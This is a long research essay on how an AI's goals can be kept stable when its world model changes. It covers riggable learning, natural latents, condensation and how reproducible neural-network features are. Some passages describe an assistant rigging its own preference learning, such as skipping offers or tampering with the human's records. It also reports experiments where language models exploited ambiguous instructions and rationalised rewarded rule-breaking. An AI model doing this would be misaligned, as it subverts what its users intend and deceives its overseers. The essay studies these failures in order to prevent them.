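An agent that skips offers to change the meaning of P is manipulating its own learning process. Armstrong and colleagues give formal conditions for riggable and uninfluenceable learning. A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. After that history, a learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), and e(h) is the average of the reward functions weighted by these probabilities.

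The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h), calculated from any point in the history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise, it is riggable. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ

The history then serves only as evidence about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true.

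Armstrong and colleagues show the difference with chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The tea assistant could do something similar if the designers required only that each reading of P apply on half of all afternoons. It would use the craving reading on the afternoons when that reading leads to coffee.

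The first of the paper's two main theorems is that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, given a large enough set of possible environments, and so leads to the same best policy. This offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the example of the child choosing a career, one of these is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

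The second theorem concerns policies that sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child asks her anyway, because it expects 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Asking the father would have given 10 points instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make such a sacrifice.

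In a grid where it knew what each parent would say, a trained agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 points. An agent whose learning process used a counterfactual went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

That counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π, and assign reward functions to each environment by working out what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed π there:

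P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all histories h

The tea assistant's default might be to offer tea every afternoon. The assistant would then use the reading of P that it would have reached by following that default, so skipping offers would gain it nothing. Direct learning of an intended reward function, which Everitt and colleagues describe, is another way to get an uninfluenceable process.

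The remedy assumes that the learning process is fixed. In the formal setting, a history is a list of symbols from a fixed set, and ρ is a function of that list. "Banker" is one of the symbols, so the agent can't redefine it. A household assistant gets camera images instead, and must use its learned model to decide which of them show an offer or an acceptance. If the assistant can choose that model, it can also choose what the process would have concluded under the default policy. The remedy also doesn't break ties. With offers every afternoon, judgement is exactly as accurate a reading of P as the original, and models A and B remain tied under any policy.

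Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers would have to work out a great deal in advance. They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. This warning applies to a design in which the agent asks people, after each change of model, what a query means, because their answers modify the learning process while it is running.

### Deliberate redefinition and convenient training

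An agent might redefine P because it has worked out that it would gain by doing so. Or training might favour models with convenient variables, without the agent ever comparing the alternatives. The evidence for these two possibilities differs.

The closest evidence for deliberate redefinition comes from language models given ambiguous instructions. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked what the user wanted, the same model always answered more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request.

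In another test, a card game had a rule of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". The test gave each model every rule twice, with the points reversed the second time, so always grouping the parts the same way gave no advantage. The stronger models tended to switch to whichever grouping earned them more points. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both groupings and argued for the one worth 90 points rather than 10.

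These experiments have limits. The researchers supplied the selfish goal in the prompt, and the models reinterpreted a user's words, not variables in their own world models. Even the best model in the card game fell far short of exploiting every ambiguity, and models trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 mostly didn't exploit them at all. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer systems. The experiments still show that a model can recognise the intended reading and act on a more profitable one.

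Models can also learn this behaviour from reward, without being told to be selfish. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning continued, models increasingly came up with reasons not to follow written principles that conflicted with what training had rewarded.

The evidence that training selects convenient models comes from systems that learn to predict and to act at the same time. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains a model of the environment together with a policy, using a single objective based on the reward the policy gets. If p(τ) is the true probability of a sequence of events τ, and R(τ) is its total reward, then in a random environment the best model by this objective is

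q(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′), summed over all sequences τ′

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and one pays 1 and the other 3. The trained model gives the second a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2. With the ordinary reward function, the model overestimates how well the policy will do, though the paper's modified reward function corrects for this. The bias arises because the objective favours optimistic models, without any decision to be optimistic. It affects probabilities rather than the choice of variables, but an objective that rewards convenient probabilities could plausibly reward convenient variables too.

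Designing an agent to plan as though its model will never change removes its reason to redefine P deliberately, but it doesn't stop a training process from favouring convenient models.

### Possible safeguards

One safeguard is to fix the abstraction map before the agent acts or knows which answers benefit it. If the designers had specified "craving or judgement" from the start, the assistant could not have switched to craving, but they couldn't specify this because the model had no such variables at the time. They could instead fix a procedure, such as using whichever map is most accurate on records from before the assistant was switched on. Skipping offers would then not help the assistant. But the procedure would still need a way to break ties, and the old records might contain nothing about the variables in a later model. Keeping a frozen copy of the old model avoids the need to choose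 a map, but its answers ignore what the assistant has learned since.

The designers could also train the model-learning part of the system on prediction alone, without the payoff. This would remove the bias in *Mismatched No More*, and it helps even when prediction can't settle which model is right. A learner that ignores payoff might adopt either model A or model B. If each is equally likely, it will be right half the time. A learner that goes by payoff will be wrong whenever the true model has the lower payoff. Training on prediction therefore replaces a systematic error with an arbitrary one, which is an improvement but not a solution. The agent's actions would also still determine much of the data, so the designers would need to control how the agent collects it.

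The designers could also test each new map against the old query. The original model gave 0.8 for do(P=1), so they could reject any map that gives a very different answer, including the craving map, which gives 0.5. But this test would also reject maps that change the answer for good reasons. If the human has given up tea on a doctor's advice, 0.8 is too high, and a map that reflected this would look like an attempt to cheat.

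Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a map is right. Suppose one map interprets do(P=1) as creating both a craving and a favourable judgement 75% of the time, and a craving alone the other 25%. Another interprets it as creating both half the time, and a favourable judgement alone the other half. Each gives exactly 0.8, so both pass. But if the human is glad of the tea afterwards only when their judgement was favourable, the first map predicts that they will be glad in 75% of cases and the second in all of them. The designers could test more queries, but models A and B show that agreement on every observation and experiment still wouldn't settle the counterfactuals.

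Penalising complicated maps would exclude some of the worst ones, such as a map that counts a craving as wanting tea only on Tuesdays. In the tea example, it would also favour "judgement" over "craving or judgement", which is equally accurate but more complicated, and the assistant would still serve tea. But if the assistant skipped offers until all three readings were equally accurate, the penalty would exclude only "craving or judgement". "Craving" and "judgement" would remain tied, so the assistant could choose "craving" and serve coffee.

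Which model is simpler also depends on the choice of variables. Model A looks simpler than model B because its equation for Y doesn't mention X. Suppose we replace Y with a new variable, W = X ⊕ Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ. Model A becomes W = X ⊕ U and model B becomes W = U, so B now looks simpler. An agent that chooses its own variables can therefore influence which model the penalty favours.

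Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem in inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. Many such pairs fit the same behaviour. One of the simplest has a reward function that is always zero and a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless. Another reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it. Its description is hardly longer than that of the sensible account.

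Armstrong and Mindermann note that how simple an account is depends on the language used to describe it, and that the sensible account would be simpler in some contrived languages. For reasonable languages, they argue that a preference for simplicity isn't enough, and that designers have to add normative assumptions that can't come from observation. For the tea query, one such assumption might be that a considered judgement counts for more than a craving.

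## Natural latents as stable variables for queries

If an agent chooses an abstraction map after its model has changed, it can pick a convenient one. Designers could instead look in advance for a variable that any later model will have to represent in some form, and write the query over that variable. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. They prove that its value carries over to other models under certain conditions, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee this in their setting. A counterfactual query also needs an intervention on the variable, which their theorem does not cover.

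### Mediation and redundancy

The setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models explain the same two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, with different latent variables. In an ontology shift, Alice is the agent before it adopts the new model and Bob is the same agent afterwards. The two models must give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂ and assign the same observations to each part, but they may differ in any other way.

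A latent Λ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, someone who already knows a die's bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. A latent is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the parts are small patches of a picture of a bike, and any one patch shows the bike's colour.

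Either condition is easy to meet alone. The whole of X₁ is a mediator, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. A constant is redundant, because nobody needs evidence to work it out. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains everything the two parts share and nothing else.

### Why the value carries over

Suppose Bob's latent Λᴮ mediates between the parts, and Alice's latent Λᴬ is redundant. Given any value of Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λᴬ, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Λᴬ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λᴮ, so it is a function of Λᴮ.

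The result also holds approximately. Uncertainty is measured in bits of entropy, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once Bob's latent is fixed, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left-hand side is the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's.

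If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that explains all the dependence between the parts. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about his model.

Alice needs the redundancy condition, which requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent. Bob can use a copy of X₁ as his latent because X₁ is a mediator, and Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. He could equally use a copy of X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well. The argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, her latent could be a constant, which would carry over to every model but be useless.

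This rules out loss of counterpart, because every possible state of the new model corresponds to a value of the old variable. It also limits redefinition, because X₁ alone determines that value. But Bob's latent may contain more information than Alice's, so the old variable can still split.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

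The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result in the first batch is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second usually has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. This is plausible, because 1,000 flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, and about 6% of possible coins are so close to fair that the majority remains uncertain by nearly a full bit.

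The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the majority by at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two batches separately halves this bound, because the first batch has no error. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is correct but loose.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is a more familiar case. If the gas is divided into chunks that each hold many molecules, any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which makes temperature redundant. Given the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk, because chaotic collisions have scrambled any connection. Temperature is therefore approximately natural. De Blanc's agent, whose goal referred to atoms that its new physics no longer contained, might have kept a usable goal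 if its designers had defined temperature this way, provided the old and new physics made the same predictions about the chunks.

### Translating an intervention

Suppose the tea assistant's human writes "tea" or "no tea" on a kitchen board at noon, depending on what they want that afternoon. At night, they write in a diary whether they wanted tea and whether they accepted a cup. The board is X₁, the diary page is X₂, and the two always match on whether the human wanted tea.

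The preference node P is then exactly natural. Either record alone reveals P, and once P is fixed, the board is constant and so independent of the diary. When the assistant learns to distinguish craving from judgement, P carries over exactly as "craving or judgement". The theorem guarantees that the assistant can tell whether P is 1 in each state of its new model, but it doesn't determine which of those states an intervention should produce. The answer to do(P=1) therefore still depends on whether the intervention creates a craving, a favourable judgement or both.

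Naturalness does put some limit on how P can split. Suppose the human's handwriting on the board were hurried whenever they had only a craving. The handwriting would then help predict whether they accepted the cup, even if we already knew that P was 1. The two records would no longer be independent given P, so mediation would fail, which would warn the designers. The split goes unnoticed in the original example because it affects only the diary.

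The definition of a natural latent also leaves the direction of causation open. Wentworth and Lorell draw diagrams with arrows, but use them only to describe how a probability distribution factorises. If wanting tea causes both records, setting P to 1 changes the board and the diary. If writing "tea" on the board gives the human the idea, setting P afterwards changes only the diary. Both accounts can produce the same distribution, and P is natural in both.

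Temperature has similar problems. Heating a gas through the walls or compressing it with a piston can bring it to the same temperature, but the compressed gas will have a higher pressure. Heating one corner leaves the gas with no single temperature for a while, so the intervention itself makes the redundancy condition fail.

The theorem can hold without helping with counterfactuals about a particular past event. In the two coin models from Emadi's example, X and Y are independent, so a constant is a natural latent and trivially carries over from one model to the other. The models still give opposite answers about what Y would have been.

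A stronger requirement would be that the two models agree about the results of interventions as well as ordinary observations. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* suggests how this might work. It proves that if a latent stays approximately natural over a mixture of probability distributions as the proportions of the mixture change, it is also approximately natural in each distribution separately. If each distribution describes what happens under one real action, such as a friend explaining the benefits of tea, a latent that passed this test would have a translatable value after each of those actions. The designers would still have to specify which action do(P=1) stands for.

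### Whether a preference qualifies

The board and diary are unusually convenient. Suppose instead that the assistant has only the human's replies to two offers of tea in the same afternoon. In the original model, the human accepts with probability 0.8 when P=1 and 0.2 when P=0, and the replies are independent given P. If P is 1 half the time, one reply leaves roughly 0.72 bits of uncertainty about P. The theorem's bound is then 1.44 bits, which is no constraint, because a variable with two values never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty.

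With ten offers in each part, the redundancy error would fall to about 0.065 bits, close to the figure for Carol's coin. But whether the human wants tea would have to stay the same through all twenty offers. A general liking for tea might last that long, but it is different from wanting a cup this afternoon.

Longer records also change which variable is natural. Suppose the human stays in one of the four states of craving and judgement for a month. Each state has a different acceptance rate, so a long run of replies identifies the state. The natural latent over two such runs is then the four-valued state, not P. P can still be worked out from either run, so it carries over to the new model, but it no longer explains everything the runs have in common.

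This is hard to detect with only one reply in each part. Given P=1, the human accepts both cups with probability 0.666, whereas independence would give 0.64. The mediation error is less than 0.01 bits, far below the redundancy error that Wentworth and Lorell accept for Carol's coin. A designer who tolerated errors of that size would miss a distinction that moves the query's answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

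Some things people care about leave no such evidence. In Wentworth's example of the friend who disappeared, the person may never observe one thing, let alone two, that reveals whether the friend is happy.

### A proof about noisy latents

A looser definition allows a latent to contain some randomness. A *stochastic* natural latent must still mediate between X₁ and X₂, but neither part has to determine it. Once one part is known, though, the other must give no further information about the latent. Researchers can look for such latents in data by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does an ordinary one with errors not much larger. The proof turned out to contain a mistake that its authors couldn't repair.

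In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, produced with help from language models and verified in the proof-checking language Lean. It shows that the total error of the best ordinary latent is at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Other contributors reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

The size of the factor matters for a variable like P. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 allows an ordinary latent with an error of 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a two-valued variable can hold. A factor of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits. The theorem also guarantees only that some ordinary latent exists, and that latent may be coarser than the one the researchers found.

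A guarantee can also come from assumptions about the world rather than about the variable. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that one training method recovers a world's latent variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables have a Gaussian distribution and change over time in a certain random way.

### How the conditions can stop holding

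The theorem applies to a particular distribution of observations, and an agent's actions help to determine that distribution. While the kitchen board is in use, the assistant can't pass off "craving" as the meaning of P, because what is written on the board would be inconsistent with that meaning whenever the human has a favourable judgement but no craving. If the assistant gains by serving coffee, it has a reason to make the board unusable, for example by losing the chalk. Without the board, one of the two parts no longer reveals P, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

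The assistant could also add information to both records. Suppose the designers had defined the query over "whatever is natural across the board and the diary", and each day the assistant puts a sticker of the same randomly chosen colour, red or blue, on both. The records now share the colour as well as the preference, so the natural latent becomes the pair of colour and preference. P can still be read from either record, and a query defined as "what the board says" would still work, but a query defined by naturalness alone would now refer partly to stickers. Similarly, if both records reach the assistant through one camera, the natural latent describes what the camera shows, which the assistant may be able to control.

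Even without interference, the guarantee tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but requires the two models to agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example of how it can fail when they only nearly agree. A message of a million random bits goes into a channel. One agent is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, and the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰.

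The natural latent is the whole message for the agent that expects a copy, and empty for the agent that expects noise. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, so about 50 bits of evidence could move an agent from one view to the other.

This matters for ontology shifts because an agent usually adopts a new model to predict better, and some of its predictions will change as a result. The theorem still applies if the changes lie outside the chosen parts. For example, the assistant could change its mind about the human's sleep without changing its predictions about the board and the diary.

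*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers several repairs. One is to use the natural latent built by resampling, or redrawing each part at random given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. This works in general, although the bound gets worse as the number of parts increases.

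A commenter doubted that the behaviour was a fault, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists think about the brain. They also suggested measuring the distance between models in a way that accounts for interventions, because good concepts are meant to help an agent control the world. A query needs a measure like this, but the comment doesn't provide one.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis and its critics

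The theorem is part of a larger research programme whose central claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises and then disputes. According to the hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will converge on certain fairly simple summaries of the world that are useful for prediction. If so, designers could expect a future model to contain most ordinary human concepts without checking for each one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before they heard the word.

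Critics have objected that the programme's definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth answers that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions, and that no evolving agent would receive data that mixed up distant regions of space. The critics were not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass.

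The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A query's designers could fix the division themselves, as with the board and the diary. But the agent must still recognise a board and a diary in its new model, so part of the original problem remains.

The critics also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard something is to compute. Some functions are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, so their output contains all the information in the input and nobody can recover it. Similarly, P might be a function of the assistant's new latents that neither the assistant nor its designers could feasibly calculate. Wentworth agreed, and said that representation had become his main topic of work.

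Wentworth also agreed that the early theorems relied too much on infinite limits. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so useful concepts are those that persist over moderate distances. The newer theorem improves on this because it applies to two finite parts and gives explicit error bounds. Two other complaints from 2023 were that there had been few experiments and that the theorems gave little support to the claim that the summaries are simple. Wentworth conceded that he had overstated what he had proved about simplicity, and defended the shortage of experiments by saying he was still looking for the right theory.

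Some concepts may not fit the definition at all. One reader gave the example of the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on a floor make three things, but you can't tell from any one of them that there are three.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival account of shared concepts, called condensation, which Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025). Ordinary compression makes data as short as possible, often by scrambling it so that it has to be unpacked before anyone can use it. Condensation instead organises data so that people can answer questions without retrieving more than they need.

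Demski gives the example of an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose questions about fluids need 50 pages of their own, questions about populations need 30, and both need the same 100 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes the shared pages, the clerk fetches 280 pages for a guest who asks about both. If one big notebook covers everything, the clerk fetches 180 pages for every guest, even one who asks only about fluids. If the equations have a separate notebook, the clerk fetches 150 pages for fluids, 130 for populations and 180 for both, with no irrelevant or duplicate pages.

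In the mathematical version, the questions are "given" variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces the number of pages. The entropy that must be read to answer any set of questions is at least the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it achieves this minimum for every set. Eisenstat proves that, for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with all of them jointly contain the same information in any two perfect condensations. An approximate version of the theorem allows some information to end up in neighbouring notebooks.

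The theories of natural latents and condensation are closely related. In a perfect condensation, the answer to any one question is enough to reconstruct every notebook with that question's tag, which is a form of redundancy. Researchers have since shown that an approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation, and that a condensation yields natural latents if its questions share no finer structure. The main difference is that a condensation can have many latents at different levels, including some that are relevant to only one question.

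This makes condensation better suited to a preference that splits. Suppose again that the human's state lasts for a month, and that the assistant has four records: the board, the diary's entries about wanting tea, and two long runs of replies. No variable is natural over all four. The board reveals only P, so a redundant variable can't distinguish craving from judgement. Without that distinction, though, the two runs of replies remain correlated. A condensation can have one notebook for P, tagged with all four records, and another for craving and judgement, tagged only with the runs of replies. The assistant can therefore keep the old concept, P, when it discovers the finer one.

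The result still depends on the choice of questions. Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observations", because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Designers could include the questions they care about, such as whether the human would be glad of the tea afterwards. They would also have to decide whether the second notebook's contents keep their usual proportions or take specified values when a query sets P to 1, because the answer still depends on that choice.

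## How stable the concepts of trained neural networks are

The natural latent theorems give conditions under which a concept must carry over to another model. Only experiments can show to what extent the concepts of real neural networks carry over. If the tea assistant's world model is a neural network, no part of it is labeled P. The designers would have to find a pattern of activity that stands for wanting tea, and find it again after each retraining. Researchers have tested similar tasks with images, text and simple reasoning problems, though not with preferences.

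### Whether different networks represent things alike

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks' numbers aren't directly comparable, but researchers can check whether both networks place the same inputs close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models given images with language models given the captions. They counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours the two models had in common, and found that more capable models shared more of them. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a more capable successor to the assistant's model would probably represent wanting tea in a similar way.

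Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found evidence of convergence among text encoders, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's lists into another's without seeing the same passage in both forms. For one pair of encoders, the translated list was closest to the right passage 99% of the time. Without translation this almost never happened, and the right passage ranked about 4,169th on average. But like de Blanc's map between ontologies, vec2vec translates only whole states, not interventions such as do(P=1).

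Later work questioned how much the networks converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, which favours networks with many layers. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled captions would normally produce.

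Gröger and colleagues retested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For a measure that compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, although the distances to those neighbours didn't match between models. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

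Further papers dispute how to read these results. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) used up to a million image–caption pairs and found that the overlap collapsed as the set grew unless they counted more neighbours. They concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test stricter.

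You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, looked beyond neighbourhoods by finding the shortest network of links that joins all the items. More capable models agreed more on these links too, but the trend flattened as You and colleagues required the links to have more nearly equal lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the earlier one about neighbourhoods. They also show that the shuffling correction alone can reverse a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. It is therefore still unclear whether overall arrangements converge.

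Even if networks share coarse structure, this may not be enough for the tea query. Two models might agree on which afternoons the human wants tea but differ on which of those afternoons involve only a craving, and the answer to do(P=1) depends on that distinction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that similarity doesn't establish what a representation is about. For example, two networks might group afternoons the same way because both track how cold the kitchen is. There is also less evidence about models that predict the effects of actions, the kind of model the assistant would need. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

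Designers may be able to make representations more reproducible. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input. They proved that two training runs can settle on different distances between the same items, however much data they have, because the distances depend on the random starting values. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this dependence. However, several of their predictions failed when they tested more realistic networks.

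### Features that change with the random seed

Designers also need a way to locate a network's concept before they can write a query over it. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds up the features' contributions to reconstruct the activity. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activity accurately while keeping few features active. Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it, so the designers might find one for "wants tea" and use it as P.

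In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such features are reproducible. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the activity of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting values. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, making the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction.

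Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with a dictionary of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

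Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a designer who found a clear "wants tea" feature could not assume another autoencoder would also find it.

Paulo and Belrose compared two descriptions of the same network, so their result doesn't show that the network's own concepts are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder, and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the network's activity and predict text. Most unstable features responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text and had little effect individually. The feature for wanting tea is therefore more likely to be stable if wanting tea has a large effect on the assistant's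 predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a stable subspace, a small set of directions that different autoencoders divide up differently. For example, every autoencoder might recover the plane in which craving and judgement vary, but one might have a feature for each while another has features for "craving with judgement" and "craving without judgement". Defining P by the plane would avoid choosing between these sets of features, but would leave open which point in the plane do(P=1) refers to.

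### Features that split and combine

A larger autoencoder can split a feature much as the assistant's new model split P. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Someone who had written a query over the original feature would have to decide which of the three to activate.

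Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They also studied two autoencoders for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. Their method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructs the model's activity more accurately, the feature has added information that the smaller one lacked. If accuracy falls, the feature probably duplicates an existing one and should replace it.

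Larger dictionaries contained some features that closely matched those in smaller dictionaries and some that did not. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A query that used this feature would have no close counterpart if the designers switched to the smallest dictionary.

Features can also combine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, and describe the same object with "blue square" alone. Training rewards activating few features, so it favours the second dictionary, which has no feature for "blue". To make an object blue, a designer would have to look up its shape and replace, say, "red square" with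 "blue square".

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are combinations of simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler ones, about four per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's components picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the breakdown is incomplete, since the simpler features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original ones.

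They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, because no size gives a unique and complete list of basic features. In the tea query, P could therefore split or disappear because someone chose a different dictionary, even if the assistant had learned nothing new. Their evidence comes from two small language models, and a different method might still find more basic units.

### Finding a variable by swapping activity

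Designers can instead start with a variable and look for the activity that plays its causal role. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with the language model Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca to answer "yes" if a price fell within a given range and "no" otherwise. Their simplest hypothesis was that Alpaca first works out whether the price is above the lower limit and then checks the upper limit.

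An *interchange intervention* tests such a hypothesis by swapping activity between two inputs:

1. Run the model on a base input, such as a price of $3.50 and a range from $1.30 to $8.55. L is true and the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input where L is false, such as a price of $2 and a range from $4 to $8.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activity thought to represent L with the activity from the source input.

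If the activity represents L, the answer should change to "no", as it would if someone set L to false in the hypothesised algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. It is a practical test of the consistency condition for causal abstraction, restricted to values that real inputs can produce.

A variable may be spread across many neurons, so Wu and colleagues trained a rotation of the activity to gather the variable into a few coordinates. For L, the best accuracy was 90%, higher than Alpaca's own 85% on the task. An algorithm that checked both limits separately reached 86%. One that treated the range as a single variable reached 72%, and one that measured the price's distance from the middle of the range reached 70%.

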